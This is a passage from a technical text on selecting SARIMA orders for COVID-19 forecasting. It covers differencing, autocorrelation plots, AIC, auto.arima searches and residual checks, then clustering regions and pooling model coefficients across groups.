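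A series differenced too many times is still stationary, so it can pass a stationarity test even if some of the differences were unnecessary. A strongly negative autocorrelation at lag 1 is a better warning sign of too many differences. For the invented 15-day series, it is −0.62 after both differences.

### Reading the autocorrelation plots

The analyst next plots the autocorrelations of the differenced series, along with its partial autocorrelations. The partial autocorrelation at lag $k$ is the part that shorter lags do not explain. Nau defines it as the coefficient on lag $k$ in a regression of the series on lags 1 to $k$. Autoregressive and moving-average series leave different traces in the two plots:

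| Model | Autocorrelation at lags 1, 2, 3 | Partial autocorrelation at lags 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| One autoregressive term, coefficient 0.6 | 0.60, 0.36, 0.22 | 0.60, 0, 0 |
| One moving-average term, coefficient −0.5 | −0.40, 0, 0 | −0.40, −0.19, −0.09 |

In the first row, the partial autocorrelations cut off after lag 1, which suggests $p=1$. In the second row, the ordinary autocorrelations cut off after lag 1, which suggests $q=1$. Penn State recommends using lags shorter than one cycle to choose these non-seasonal terms. Lags 7, 14 and 21 help choose $P$ and $Q$ in the same way, though Gu finds partial autocorrelations less helpful for seasonal autoregressive terms.

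These patterns are exact only for an infinitely long series. After both differences, the SARIMA$(0,1,1)(0,1,1)_7$ model from the worked forecast, with $\theta=-0.5$ and $\Theta=-0.6$, has autocorrelations of −0.40 at lag 1, −0.44 at lag 7 and 0.18 at lags 6 and 8. Differencing sixty days of counts this way leaves 52 values, and a series of 52 unrelated values has sample autocorrelations within about ±0.27 at 95% of lags. The autocorrelations at lags 6 and 8 would therefore be too small to distinguish from noise. On a plot of 20 lags, about one would also fall outside this range by chance.

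Even a clear plot may suggest several models, because the pattern depends on how many times the series is differenced. Nau shows a series that looks autoregressive after one difference, suggesting ARIMA(1,1,0) or (2,1,0), but looks like a moving average after two, suggesting ARIMA(0,2,1). ARIMA(1,1,2) was slightly better than the other models he tried. The plots are therefore most useful for ruling out poor candidates and setting the range of a search.

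### Comparing candidates by AIC

The Akaike information criterion (AIC) scores each candidate by its fit and its number of coefficients:

$$\text{AIC}=-2\log L+2K$$

Here $L$ is the maximised likelihood and $K$ the number of estimated values, including $\sigma^2$. Lower is better, so an extra coefficient has to raise $\log L$ by more than 1 to be worth including. For short series, *Estimation and order selection*, a section of a forecasting textbook, prefers a corrected version with a stronger penalty:

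$$\text{AICc}=\text{AIC}+\frac{2K(K+1)}{T-K-1}$$

A model with 16 coefficients and a variance has $K=17$. The correction adds 3.4 to its score when the series has $T=200$ values, and 14.6 when it has 60.

AIC values are comparable only between models with the same $d$ and $D$. The likelihood refers to the differenced series, so changing the differencing changes the data that the model has to explain. In the worked example, where the one-day errors had a standard deviation of 8 cases, each day adds about 7 to $-2\log L$:

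$$\log(2\pi\times8^2)+1=7.0$$

A seasonal difference removes the first seven days from the calculation. If the errors stay the same size, AIC falls by about 49 even though the forecasts are no better. Some software keeps the early days by treating the values before the series began as unknown, with a very large variance. According to *Automatic Time Series Forecasting*, choosing $d$ and $D$ by AIC with this method tends to produce too many differences.

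Among models with equal differencing, the lowest AIC is often only slightly below the next lowest. Adding a coefficient to a model cannot reduce its likelihood, so even a useless one raises AIC by at most 2. In a study of Belo Horizonte, Brazil, the two best models had AICs of 9,365.7 and 9,368.0.

Duangchaemkarn and colleagues show how little such gaps reveal about forecasts. They fitted 36 combinations to each Thai series, all with $d=D=1$, so their AIC comparison was valid. They then compared the five models with the lowest AIC against observed counts. The results for daily cases were:

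| Model, with $s=7$ | AIC | RMSE (cases) |
|---|---|---|
| (1,1,1)(0,1,1) | 1,336.32 | 1,931 |
| (1,1,1)(0,1,2) | 1,336.41 | 2,230 |
| (1,1,1)(1,1,1) | 1,336.42 | 2,281 |
| (0,1,1)(1,1,1) | 1,338.13 | 3,185 |
| (1,1,2)(0,1,1) | 1,338.29 | 1,999 |

The AIC values of the five models span 2 points, while the largest error is 65% above the smallest. The model with the worst AIC has the second-lowest error. The choice of model makes little difference for deaths, where RMSEs range from 8.90 to 9.27.

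### Searching automatically

A grid search fits every combination of the six orders within chosen limits, and the number of combinations grows quickly as those limits rise. auto.arima instead uses a stepwise search. After fixing $d$ and $D$, it fits four starting models, ranging from one with no autoregressive or moving-average terms to SARIMA$(2,d,2)(1,D,1)_s$, and keeps the one with the lowest score. It then tries up to 17 variations of that model, such as changing one order by 1, changing $p$ and $q$ together, or adding a constant. Whenever a variation scores better, the search continues from that model, and it stops when no variation scores better.

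The function also discards models that are difficult to fit or whose coefficients are close to the mathematically allowed limits. By default, it tries at most 94 models, with $p$ and $q$ up to 5 and $P$ and $Q$ up to 2.

A stepwise search can miss a better model two steps away. *Estimating the ARMA orders*, a section of an online course text, applies auto.arima to 1,000 simulated values from a model with two autoregressive terms. The stepwise search starts at ARIMA(2,0,2), finds no better neighbour and stops, with an AICc of 2,831.2. The full search finds the correct orders, (2,0,0), with a lower AICc of 2,827.6. A second experiment uses 100 simulated series of 100 values each, with true coefficients of 0.8 and 0.1, and lets the function choose only the number of autoregressive terms. It chooses one term for 71 series, two (the correct number) for 22 and three for 7. Because the second coefficient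 is so small, 100 values are usually too few to detect it.

freerangestats.info's *Success rates of automated ARIMA fitting* (2015) tests full searches on longer series. With one autoregressive coefficient of 0.5, auto.arima recovered the true orders in 29% of series with 20 values and 41% of series with 10,240. The true rate is somewhat higher, because the test counted a correct model with an added constant as wrong.

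The same experiment never recovered a model with three autoregressive and three moving-average terms in 5,000 attempts. The function could not have chosen that model, because full searches allow at most 5 terms in total by default, a limit the post overlooks.

### Different orders with nearly the same forecasts

Failing to find the true orders is less serious than it sounds, because different orders can describe almost the same behaviour. The unnecessarily complicated model from the stepwise search above is a good example. Leaving out its constant, the fitted ARIMA(2,0,2) is

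$$(1-0.2795B-0.5938B^2)\,y_t=(1+0.4861B-0.0943B^2)\,e_t$$

Both sides factor like ordinary quadratics:

$$(1-0.923B)(1+0.643B)\,y_t=(1-0.149B)(1+0.635B)\,e_t$$

The factors $(1+0.643B)$ and $(1+0.635B)$ are nearly equal and almost cancel. Removing them leaves a model with one autoregressive and one moving-average term. The psi weights, the shares of a surprise carried into later forecasts, are almost the same for this shorter model, the original and the ARIMA(2,0,0) from the full search:

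| Steps after the surprise | ARIMA(2,0,2) | After cancelling, ARIMA(1,0,1) | ARIMA(2,0,0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.766 | 0.774 | 0.768 |
| 2 | 0.713 | 0.715 | 0.729 |
| 3 | 0.654 | 0.660 | 0.667 |
| 7 | 0.476 | 0.479 | 0.477 |

Near-cancellation makes the individual coefficients almost meaningless, because many other pairs of nearly equal factors would fit about as well. The first autoregressive coefficient is 0.28 with a standard error of 1.13 in the ARIMA(2,0,2), compared with 0.77 and a standard error of 0.03 in the ARIMA(2,0,0). A large standard error in a model with several autoregressive and moving-average terms is therefore a reason to try fewer terms. For the same reason, two regions with different fitted orders need not have different epidemics.

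The choice of orders is even less stable during an outbreak, because the series behaves differently as it grows. While cases are accelerating, each day's change resembles the previous day's, so the differenced series has positive autocorrelation. Under Nau's rules, the analyst would then add an autoregressive term or another difference. Once cases level off, daily noise dominates, the autocorrelation at lag 1 turns negative, and a moving-average term fits better. An analyst who repeats the procedure every month may therefore get different orders each time. Using only the latest phase instead of the whole history avoids mixing these phases but leaves little data.

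### Checking residuals and held-out days

To check the residuals for leftover autocorrelation, the Ljung-Box test combines their first $h$ autocorrelations, $r_1$ to $r_h$, into one number:

$$Q=n(n+2)\sum_{k=1}^{h}\frac{r_k^2}{n-k}$$

The analyst compares $Q$ with a chi-squared distribution, usually with $h$ degrees of freedom minus the number of fitted autoregressive and moving-average coefficients. A large $Q$ indicates that autocorrelation remains in the residuals. Suppose a leftover weekly pattern gives 115 residuals an autocorrelation of 0.3 at lag 7 and none at shorter lags. Then $Q$ over seven lags is 11.2. The model passes at the 5% level with seven degrees of freedom, where the threshold is 14.1, but fails if the analyst subtracts three for fitted coefficients, which lowers the threshold to 9.5.

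In the Thai study, all 15 shortlisted models for cases, deaths and recoveries passed the test, so it did not help to choose between them. The published $Q$ and p-values match a test of lag 1 alone (for the chosen model of daily cases, $Q$ is 0.14 and p is 0.71). Such a test cannot detect a weekly pattern left in the residuals.

In *Forecasting the dynamics of cumulative COVID-19 cases (confirmed, recovered and deaths)*, ArunKumar, Kalaga and colleagues (2021) relied more on residuals. They modelled cumulative counts for 16 countries up to late July 2020, fitting to the first 80% of each series and testing on the rest. They began with an automatic search and raised the orders by hand if the residuals were still autocorrelated. For confirmed cases in the United States, the search selected ARIMA(0,2,0), with an AIC of 3,113.8, but its residuals were autocorrelated at higher lags. Raising the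 orders by hand to ARIMA(7,2,1) removed this autocorrelation and lowered the AIC to 3,025. Both models difference the series twice, so their AICs can be compared, and the lower value shows that the automatic search stopped too early. The seven autoregressive terms cover one week, which lets a model without seasonal terms follow the weekly cycle.

Their comparison between ARIMA and SARIMA is less convincing. For confirmed cases, the SARIMA models had the lower AIC in 14 of 16 countries but the lower test RMSE in only 5. In Peru, adding a single seasonal coefficient lowered AIC by about 190, but the test RMSE rose from 3,000 to 5,220 cases. Such a large drop in AIC from one coefficient suggests that the two likelihoods covered different numbers of days. The search also included cycles of 3, 7 and 12 days and selected 3 for four countries and 12 for Peru, although neither length matches an obvious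 calendar cycle.

The paper gives three different sets of seasonal orders for its United States SARIMA model. It favours this model over ARIMA, although the SARIMA model has the higher RMSE (19,000 against 14,300). The two models' forecasts for 1 September 2020 differed by only 2,677 cases in a total of about 6.5 million. In Brazil, the SARIMA forecast for mid-September was about 2 million cases above the ARIMA forecast of 5.9 million. The choice of orders may therefore affect forecasts much more in some countries than in others.

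One region usually has too few held-out days to settle such disagreements, even though they measure forecasts directly. *Automatic Time Series Forecasting* prefers AIC for this reason, despite its weaknesses. Held-out days also stop being a fair test once the analyst has used them to choose a model. If 20 models are equally good and their measured errors vary independently by chance, with a standard deviation of 10%, the best of them will look about 19% better than average. The real effect is smaller because models fitted to the same data make similar errors, but it still tends to make the chosen model look better than it is. A fair procedure needs separate periods for fitting, choosing and scoring, with the scoring period last.

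Neither study kept the data used to choose the orders separate from the data used to test the forecasts. ArunKumar and colleagues chose the orders that best matched the test data. For deaths, the Thai study reports the same errors for model selection and for the 28-day forecast, an RMSE of 8.90 and a MAPE of 5.82%. Its figures for cases are harder to interpret, because the chosen model has an RMSE of 1,931 in the selection table and 10,998 for the 28-day forecast, while the text gives 7,809.

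The week-by-week results for Thailand are more informative because Duangchaemkarn and colleagues moved the forecast origin forward seven days at a time. The MAPE for cases was 11.4% and 8.7% in the first two weeks of April, then 21.7% and 29.0% as cases fell quickly. At 28 days it was 55.1%. The forecasts trailed the observed counts by roughly five to seven days, as would a forecast that mainly repeated last week's values. The study has no seasonal naïve forecast for comparison, so it doesn't show how much the careful choice of orders improved accuracy.

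### How much tuning is worth

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Empirical Quantitative Analysis of COVID-19 Forecasting Models*, tried to measure this gain. They forecast daily confirmed cases and deaths in California, New York, Texas, Minnesota and Hawaii, 7 and 28 days ahead. All the test periods ended on 15 May 2021. They compared three models:

- SARIMA with a weekly cycle.
- SEIR-HCD, a compartmental model with added groups for hospitalised, critically ill and dead people.
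- ACTS, a neural network that looks for similar stretches in the histories of other regions.

Each model had three possible training periods. The shortest began on 15 December 2020, around when vaccines arrived. The next covered 200 days, and the longest began with the first case in each state. For the 7-day forecast in California, these periods contained 145, 200 and 469 days.

For SARIMA, the study applied a Box-Cox transformation and then searched a grid with $p$, $q$, $P$ and $Q$ from 0 to 4, $d$ of 1 or 2, and $D$ from 0 to 2, which gives 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 × 2 × 3 = 3,750 combinations per series. Nau advises keeping $D$ at 1 or below, $d+D$ at 2 or below, and usually $P+Q$ at 1 or below, which would leave 225 of the 3,750. The study excluded combinations for which the estimation did not converge.

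Zhao and colleagues then changed one thing at a time from a baseline: the model, the training length or the settings within a model, which they call hyperparameter tuning. The baseline was SEIR-HCD, the middle performer of the three, with 200 days of data and settings that gave average accuracy. Their accuracy score is 1 minus a root mean squared relative error, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The average gains over the five states were:

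| Forecast | Choice of model | Training length | Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases, 7 days | 27.38% | 21.98% | 15.71% |
| Cases, 28 days | 27.96% | 16.44% | 10.33% |
| Deaths, 7 days | 27.15% | 17.87% | 11.96% |
| Deaths, 28 days | 19.04% | 14.79% | 9.62% |

Tuning gave the smallest gain in every row, and the ranking was the same for six other error measures. The choices that improved the forecasts most could also worsen them most. For 28-day case forecasts, the gap between the best and worst option was 35.50% for the model, 13.97% for training length and 9.28% for tuning.

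The exact sizes of these gains are not very reliable. Each horizon has only one test period, and the 7-day period lies inside the 28-day one, so all the results depend on four weeks in spring 2021. The study also appears to have compared settings on the same days it used to score the forecasts. For the 7-day case forecasts, the three gains match the published gaps between the best and worst options to two decimal places. That would require the baseline to be the worst option each time, so one set of numbers is probably a copying error. Measured by MAE instead, the gain from tuning on that task was 19.68%, close to the 21.68% gain from training length.

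The ranking is more reliable than the sizes of the gains. Tuning covered hundreds or thousands of combinations, compared with only three training lengths, so it had far more chances to match the test days by luck. This should have exaggerated the gain from tuning, yet tuning still ranked last. Excluding failed fits and infinite scores has the opposite effect, because it hides some of the damage that a bad setting can do.

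It is less certain how far the result applies to SARIMA orders. If Zhao and colleagues held the model at its baseline as described, the tuning gains come from SEIR-HCD settings such as the incubation period, not from $p$ or $Q$. Their results also average over five very different states. In Hawaii, median daily deaths were zero, which leaves little pattern for any order to capture. The study supports spending effort on the model and the training period before refining orders, but it does not measure how much forecasts would improve with better SARIMA orders.

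### Repeating the search for hundreds of regions

Even an exhaustive search is feasible for one region. ArunKumar and colleagues needed about 6 seconds to fit a SARIMA model on an ordinary computer, so trying 3,750 combinations of orders for one series would take a little over 6 hours. A country with 300 districts has 600 series of cases and deaths, which would take the same computer 156 days. That is too slow for forecasts that need updating every week or so. A stepwise search of 94 models per series would cut the time to about four days, and faster software or more computers would reduce it further.

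Human judgement is harder to speed up. At ten minutes per series, inspecting the plots and residuals for all 600 models takes 100 hours per update. Automatic checks also produce false alarms when there are this many models. Even if every model were adequate, a Ljung-Box test at the 5% level would reject about 30 of them.

Orders chosen separately for each district would differ for no epidemiological reason. In the simulation with 100 series from one process, auto.arima selected three different orders, and the correct one was not the most common. Using one order for all regions would remove this kind of noise.

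## Grouping regions and sharing parameters within a group

Using one set of orders for every region also ignores any real differences between regions. A compromise is to share orders or coefficients only within groups of similar regions. The analyst must then decide which regions to group and how much of the model each group should share.

### Grouping by fixed traits

The simplest way to group regions is by traits that hardly change during an epidemic, such as population density, age structure, income or location. This data is available before the first case, and errors in the case counts do not affect it. The study of US counties with socioeconomic data groups them this way.

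K-means is the most common algorithm for forming such groups. It treats each region $i$ as a list of feature values $x_i$ and looks for the $G$ groups that minimise

$$\sum_{g=1}^{G}\sum_{i\in C_g}\lVert x_i-m_g\rVert^2$$

Here $C_g$ is the set of regions in group $g$, and the centre $m_g$ is the average of their features. The algorithm starts from $G$ trial centres and assigns each region to the nearest one. It then moves each centre to the average of its regions' features and repeats both steps until no region changes group. The result can depend on the starting centres, so analysts usually run the algorithm many times and keep the grouping with the lowest total.

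Features need a common scale, because otherwise the one with the largest numbers dominates. Consider three invented districts:

| District | People per km² | Share aged over 65 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 25% |
| B | 300 | 24% |
| C | 150 | 12% |

Without scaling, A is 200 from B but only 52 from C, almost entirely because of density. Suppose the standard deviation across the country is 1,000 people per km² for density and 5 percentage points for age. Dividing each feature by its standard deviation puts A 0.3 from B and 2.6 from C, which is more sensible. The analyst is still implicitly giving each feature equal importance, and the algorithm doesn't check whether density or age matters for the forecasts.

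Regional characteristics such as population density often matter less than expected. *Learning trends of COVID-19 using semi-supervised clustering* (Michael, Zhu and Melnykov, 2020) grouped regions by their epidemic curves and placed densely populated Germany, Denmark and Austria with sparsely populated Wyoming, Utah and Idaho. Location can be more informative. *A scalable pipeline for COVID-19* (Abdussalam, Mertel and colleagues, 2022) compared regions of Germany, Czechia and Poland within 100 km of each other. Neighbouring regions tended to have similar case rates, but less so when a national border lay between them.

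### Grouping by the shape of the epidemic curve

Analysts can also group regions by the counts themselves. They convert the counts to cases per 100,000 people, or rescale each curve to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 if only the shape should matter. K-means can then cluster the curves using each day as a feature, but it compares them date by date, so two identical waves a week apart look very different.

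Two other methods allow for such shifts. K-shape slides one curve along the other and measures how strongly they correlate at the best position. Dynamic time warping also lets the curves stretch: it pairs each day of one curve with one or more days of the other, in order, and finds the pairing with the smallest total difference. Suppose three regions have the following counts:

| Region | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | Day 5 | Day 6 |
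|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 10 | 30 | 10 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 10 | 30 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 10 | 30 | 30 | 10 | 0 |

Compared date by date, A and B differ by a total of 60 cases. With dynamic time warping, the difference is zero, because B is the same wave one day earlier. But the difference between A and C is also zero, even though C's peak lasts twice as long. K-shape cannot stretch the curves, and by its measure A is closer to B than to C. This is an advantage for forecasting, because a forecast should also predict how long a peak lasts.

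Each curve can also be summarised by a set of features. Gohari, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2022), in *Clustering of countries according to the COVID-19 incidence and mortality rates*, calculated 27 features for each country, including the mean, the slope, the largest change from one week to the next, and the ratio of early to late change. Many of these measure nearly the same thing, which k-means would count several times, so the researchers used factor analysis to combine the features into a few uncorrelated scores before grouping the countries. They also summed the daily counts by week. This removes the weekly cycle, so their groups contain no information about the seasonal part of a daily SARIMA model.

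Oliveira and Moral (2021), in *Global short-term forecasting of COVID-19 cases*, grouped 214 countries and territories using part of a forecasting model. In that model, the logarithm of the expected count for country $i$ on day $t$ is $\gamma_{it}$, plus a correction on outlying days, where

$$\gamma_{it}=\phi_{it}\,\gamma_{i,t-1}+\eta_{it}$$

The coefficient $\phi_{it}$ changes smoothly over time, and $\eta_{it}$ is a random shock. The study took the last 60 values of $\gamma$ for each country, up to 25 November 2020, and used dynamic time warping to measure the distances between these series. It then grouped the countries by Ward's method, which starts with every country on its own and repeatedly merges the two groups whose merger adds least to the variation within groups, and stopped at ten groups. Spain, the United Kingdom and Russia were very similar, as were India and the United States.

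On most days, $\gamma$ is the logarithm of the expected count, so the method in effect compares smoothed case curves. The paper describes this as clustering on a time-varying autoregressive parameter, but $\gamma$ is not the coefficient $\phi$. The method also doesn't adjust for population. If one country has ten times as many cases as another, their values of $\gamma$ differ by 2.3 every day, however similar the waves. This may be one reason why large countries ended up together. Oliveira and Moral don't use the groups in their forecasts. They intended the groups to help governments find countries in a similar situation and compare policies.

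### Choosing the number of groups

The k-means total always falls as the number of groups rises, and it reaches zero when every region has its own group. The elbow method is to plot the total against the number of groups and choose the number at which the curve flattens. Suppose six regions have values of 1, 2, 3, 9, 10 and 11 on a single feature. The total is 100 for one group, 4 for two, 2.5 for three and 1 for four, so the elbow is at two.

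The silhouette method checks how well each region fits its group. Let $a_i$ be the average distance from region $i$ to the other members of its group, and $b_i$ the average distance to the members of the nearest other group. The silhouette is

$$s_i=\frac{b_i-a_i}{\max(a_i,b_i)}$$

The silhouette score is close to 1 for a region that fits its group well and negative for one that is closer to another group. A region alone in its group scores 0. The region with a value of 3 has $a=1.5$ and $b=7$, so its score is 0.79. The average over all six regions is 0.83 with two groups and 0.49 with three, which again favours two groups.

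Real epidemic data seldom form such clear groups. Gohari and colleagues used an elbow plot and a related criterion to choose three groups for the case curves of 206 countries, with 133, 58 and 15 countries in each. The largest group has about two thirds of the countries and is still very mixed, so sharing one model across it is close to sharing one across all of them.

For clusters that come from a statistical model, the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) is an alternative. It resembles AIC but replaces the penalty of 2 per estimated value with $\log n$, where $n$ is the number of observations. Michael and colleagues used it for 74 regions: 23 European countries, the 50 US states and the District of Columbia. Their data were cumulative cases and deaths per 100,000 people up to April 2020, counted from the day each region passed one case per 100,000. They assumed that all regions in a group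 follow the same S-shaped curve,

$$h(t)=a\,(1+be^{-ct})^{-\gamma}$$

with one set of coefficients for cases and another for deaths. The coefficient $a$ is the level at which the curve flattens out. Among solutions with one to seven groups, BIC was lowest for six:

| Members | Regions | Final cases per 100,000 | Final deaths per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finland, Greece, Texas, Oregon and others | 14 | 232 | 9 |
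| Germany, Portugal, California, Illinois and others | 40 | 554 | 29 |
| Belgium, France, Italy, Netherlands, Spain, Sweden, United Kingdom | 7 | 818 | 140 |
| Ireland, Switzerland, Massachusetts, Pennsylvania and others | 7 | 2,194 | 200 |
| South Dakota | 1 | 3,218 | 11 |
| New York, New Jersey, Connecticut, Louisiana, Michigan | 5 | 7,497 | 822 |

The final levels are extrapolations that assume unchanged policies. South Dakota forms its own group because it had many cases but few deaths, which the paper links to an outbreak among relatively young workers at a meat-processing plant. This grouping is useful as a description, but it leaves South Dakota with no other region to share a model with.

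Using BIC probably also gave too many groups here, because the model treats the errors in cumulative counts as independent. If a region is above its group's curve for three weeks, the likelihood counts this as 21 separate pieces of evidence that the region belongs elsewhere. An extra group adds 12 estimated values, so its penalty is about 96 if each of the roughly 2,900 region-days counts as an observation. Evidence counted this many times can easily outweigh that penalty.

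None of these criteria measures forecast accuracy. Montero-Manso and Hyndman (2020), in *Principles and Algorithms for Forecasting Groups of Time Series*, argue that we can say how related a group of series is only for a specified forecasting model and error measure. The natural test is to try several numbers of groups and compare their forecasts on held-out days.

Such a test also needs random groups as a control. Montero-Manso and Hyndman randomly divided the monthly series of a large forecasting competition into ten equal parts and fitted one autoregression to each part. The forecasts were better than those from a single autoregression for all the series, simply because ten models are more flexible than one. An improvement after clustering is therefore evidence that the clusters are meaningful only if random groups of the same sizes do worse.

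### The distance between fitted models

Two series from the same model can look less alike than two series from different models, because each series has its own random shocks. *K-ARMA Models for Clustering Time Series Data* (2022) gives an example with three simulated series. Series 1 and 2 come from the same AR(1) model, which has one autoregressive term, with a coefficient of −0.5. Series 3 comes from an AR(1) model with a coefficient of 0.5. The Euclidean distance, which compares the values date by date, is 1.46 between series 1 and 2 but only 1.05 between series 1 and 3.

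If the aim is to share orders or coefficients, it therefore makes sense to compare the fitted models directly. Comparing their orders is not enough, and neither is comparing their coefficients one by one. Piccolo (1990), in *A Distance Measure for Classifying ARIMA Models*, proposed a better method. Almost any ARIMA model can be rewritten as a weighted sum of past values alone:

$$y_t=\pi_1y_{t-1}+\pi_2y_{t-2}+\pi_3y_{t-3}+\dots+e_t$$

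The distance between models $X$ and $Y$ is the Euclidean distance between their weights:

$$d(X,Y)=\sqrt{\sum_{j=1}^{\infty}(\pi_{j,X}-\pi_{j,Y})^2}$$

Piccolo (2010) explains in *The Autoregressive Metric for Comparing Time Series Models* that the distance between two models is zero only if they produce the same forecasts from the same past values. *Spillovers and Co-movements in Multivariate Volatility* (2026) applies this measure to models of financial markets.

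For an AR(1) model, the only weight is the coefficient itself. An MA(1) model, which has one moving-average term, can be written as $e_t=y_t-\theta e_{t-1}$. Substituting the same equation for each earlier error gives weights of $\theta$, $-\theta^2$, $\theta^3$ and so on:

| Model | $\pi_1$ | $\pi_2$ | $\pi_3$ | $\pi_4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AR(1), coefficient 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| MA(1), coefficient 0.3 | 0.3 | −0.09 | 0.027 | −0.008 |
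| AR(1), coefficient 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The AR(1) and MA(1) models with a coefficient of 0.3 have different orders, but the distance between them is only

$$\sqrt{0.09^2+0.027^2+0.008^2+\dots}=0.094$$

The two AR(1) models, with coefficients of 0.3 and 0.8, have the same orders but are 0.5 apart. If the series has been 10 above its mean for some time, the AR(1) model with a coefficient of 0.3 forecasts a value 3.0 above the mean for the next day, and the MA(1) model with the same coefficient forecasts 2.3 above. The AR(1) model with a coefficient of 0.8 forecasts 8.0 above. Matching orders are therefore a poor sign of similarity, so grouping regions by the orders that an automatic search selected would be a mistake.

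Larger models have the same problem. Piccolo compares an ARMA(2,1), an ARMA(3,2) and an ARMA(4,3) model that differ only by factors that nearly cancel. The distances between their coefficients range from 0.87 to 1.91, but the distances between their autoregressive weights are only 0.08 to 0.23.

The weights also reflect differencing. The naïve forecast puts a weight of 1 on yesterday's value, and the seasonal naïve forecast puts a weight of 1 on the value from the same day last week, so the distance between them is $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$. If only one of two regions' models has a seasonal difference, that difference can account for most of the distance between the models. Piccolo recommends particular care when it is unclear whether a series needs differencing.

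The distance ignores the size of the random errors and the timing of the waves. Two regions can have zero distance between them while one is at its peak and the other has no outbreak. The distance is appropriate for grouping regions to share coefficients, but not for grouping regions to add their counts together.

More seriously, analysts only have estimates of the weights. Maharaj (1994), in *A Significance Test for Classifying ARMA Models*, simulated series of 200 values from various models, including the AR(1) and MA(1) models with a coefficient of 0.3. The estimated distance between these two was 0.32, more than three times the true value. For the corresponding pair with coefficients of −0.3, it was 0.06. With only 56 days of data, even two regions with the same AR(1) coefficient of 0.5 would appear to be 0.13 apart on average. Clustering short series by their fitted models therefore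 partly sorts regions by estimation error, which sharing parameters was supposed to reduce.

### What a group can share

The least a group can share is its orders. Abdussalam and colleagues went furthest in this direction in their pipeline for Germany, Czechia and Poland, which downloads new data every day and updates its forecasts automatically. They fixed the orders in advance instead of searching for them, to keep the model consistent and avoid overfitting. With fixed orders for all regions, the procedure is:

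1. Choose one set of orders, for example SARIMA$(0,1,1)(0,1,1)_7$.
2. Estimate the coefficients separately for each region.
3. When new data arrive, estimate the coefficients again but keep the orders.

Fitting the 600 series of a country with 300 districts takes an hour at 6 seconds per fit, compared with about four days for a stepwise search.

The pipeline averages the SARIMA forecast with one from exponential smoothing. It was tested on Saxony and its counties, with a new forecast every Wednesday from 5 January to 18 May 2022. SARIMA on daily data without a Box-Cox transformation had the lowest percentage errors at all four horizons, from one to four weeks, ahead of both the same model with the transformation and a non-seasonal ARIMA model of weekly data. The paper does not state the orders or compare them with automatically chosen ones, so it shows that fixed orders are practical but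 not whether they are more accurate.

To share orders within a group instead, the analyst can add up the evidence from its members:

1. Form the groups, and choose the same $d$ and $D$ for all regions in a group.
2. Fit each candidate model to each region separately.
3. Add up the AIC values of each candidate over all regions in the group.
4. Choose the candidate with the lowest sum, and keep each region's own coefficients.

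Adding up the AIC values across regions removes much of the noise from the choice of parameters. Suppose each region's series has 60 values and a partial autocorrelation of 0.3 at some lag. Because of chance variation, AIC would leave out the term at that lag in roughly one region in six, but the sum over 20 independent regions would almost never leave it out.

Sharing parameters within a group does not make the search faster, because every candidate still has to run on every region. Searching only one representative region per group would be faster. With ten groups, a stepwise search for cases and deaths would take about three hours. Maharaj describes an early version of this approach from 1980, in which researchers fitted one ARIMA model to a representative of each group to avoid modelling many series. Maharaj adds that using a representative is safe only if no two series in the group differ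 significantly, a condition that several of the clusters in the simulation did not meet.

A group can also share its coefficients, which is known as pooling. For an autoregression, Montero-Manso and Hyndman pool the data as follows:

1. Divide each region's series by a measure of its size, so that large regions do not dominate.
2. For each region and day, write down the value and the preceding $p$ values as one row of a table.
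3. Stack the rows of all regions and estimate one set of coefficients by least squares.
4. Forecast each region by applying these coefficients to its own latest values.

The regions still get different forecasts because their recent counts differ. Each row must contain values from only one region, so the analyst cannot simply join the series end to end. For models with moving-average terms, the software can instead maximise the sum of the regions' log-likelihoods, with common coefficients but a separate error variance for each region.

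Pooling also allows models with more lags. With 56 days of data, one region gives 42 rows for estimating 14 daily lag coefficients, while 20 pooled regions give 840. In a set of 617 monthly series, a single autoregression with 25 lags, fitted to all the series, produced better forecasts than separate ARIMA models with about 1,600 coefficients in total. At least one team in the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub also used a pooled autoregression.

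Finally, a group can share a single series:

1. Add up the daily counts of all its regions.
2. Fit one SARIMA model to the total and forecast it.
3. Divide the forecast among the regions by their recent shares of the total.

Summing counts across regions reduces random variation relative to the mean. If 20 districts each expect 25 cases a day and their counts vary independently with a Poisson distribution, the standard deviation is 20% of the mean for one district but 4.5% for their sum. However, the sum can hide opposite trends. Suppose weekly cases double from 100 to 200 in one region and halve from 200 to 100 in another. The total stays at 300, and a model of the total would probably forecast 300 again, which the regions' latest shares would split into 200 and 100. If both trends continue, the true counts will be 400 and 50.

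Summing regional series can also produce a total whose model orders suit none of the regions. For example, the sum of two independent AR(1) series with different coefficients generally follows an ARMA(2,1) model.

### When pooling improves the coefficients

Whether regions should share coefficients depends on how much their true values differ and how precisely each region can estimate its own. An AR(1) model shows this most simply. With $T$ days of data and a true coefficient $\phi$, the standard error of the estimate is approximately

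$$s=\sqrt{\frac{1-\phi^2}{T}}$$

For $\phi=0.5$ and 56 days, $s=\sqrt{0.75/56}=0.116$. Two estimates of 0.4 and 0.6 are therefore quite compatible with the same true coefficient.

Now suppose a group has $N$ regions whose true coefficients vary around a common mean with a standard deviation of $\tau$. The mean squared error of a separate estimate is $s^2$. The pooled estimate is roughly the average over all regions, so its random error has a variance of only $s^2/N$. But it also misses each region's own deviation from the group average, which has a variance of $\tau^2(1-1/N)$. If the regions are independent, pooling is better when

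$$\frac{s^2}{N}+\tau^2\left(1-\frac{1}{N}\right)<s^2$$

Subtracting $s^2/N$ from both sides and dividing by $1-1/N$ leaves $\tau<s$. In this example, full pooling beats separate estimation if the standard deviation of the true coefficients is below 0.116. This threshold doesn't depend on the number of regions, although larger groups gain more from pooling when their standard deviation is below it. With 224 days of data, four times as many, the threshold falls to 0.058, so pooling is most useful early in an epidemic.

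Partial pooling avoids an all-or-nothing choice by moving each region's estimate $\hat\phi_i$ part of the way toward the group average $\bar\phi$:

$$\tilde\phi_i=w\,\hat\phi_i+(1-w)\,\bar\phi,\qquad w=\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+s^2}$$

The steps are:

1. Estimate the coefficient for each region separately.
2. Calculate the average and the variance of these estimates.
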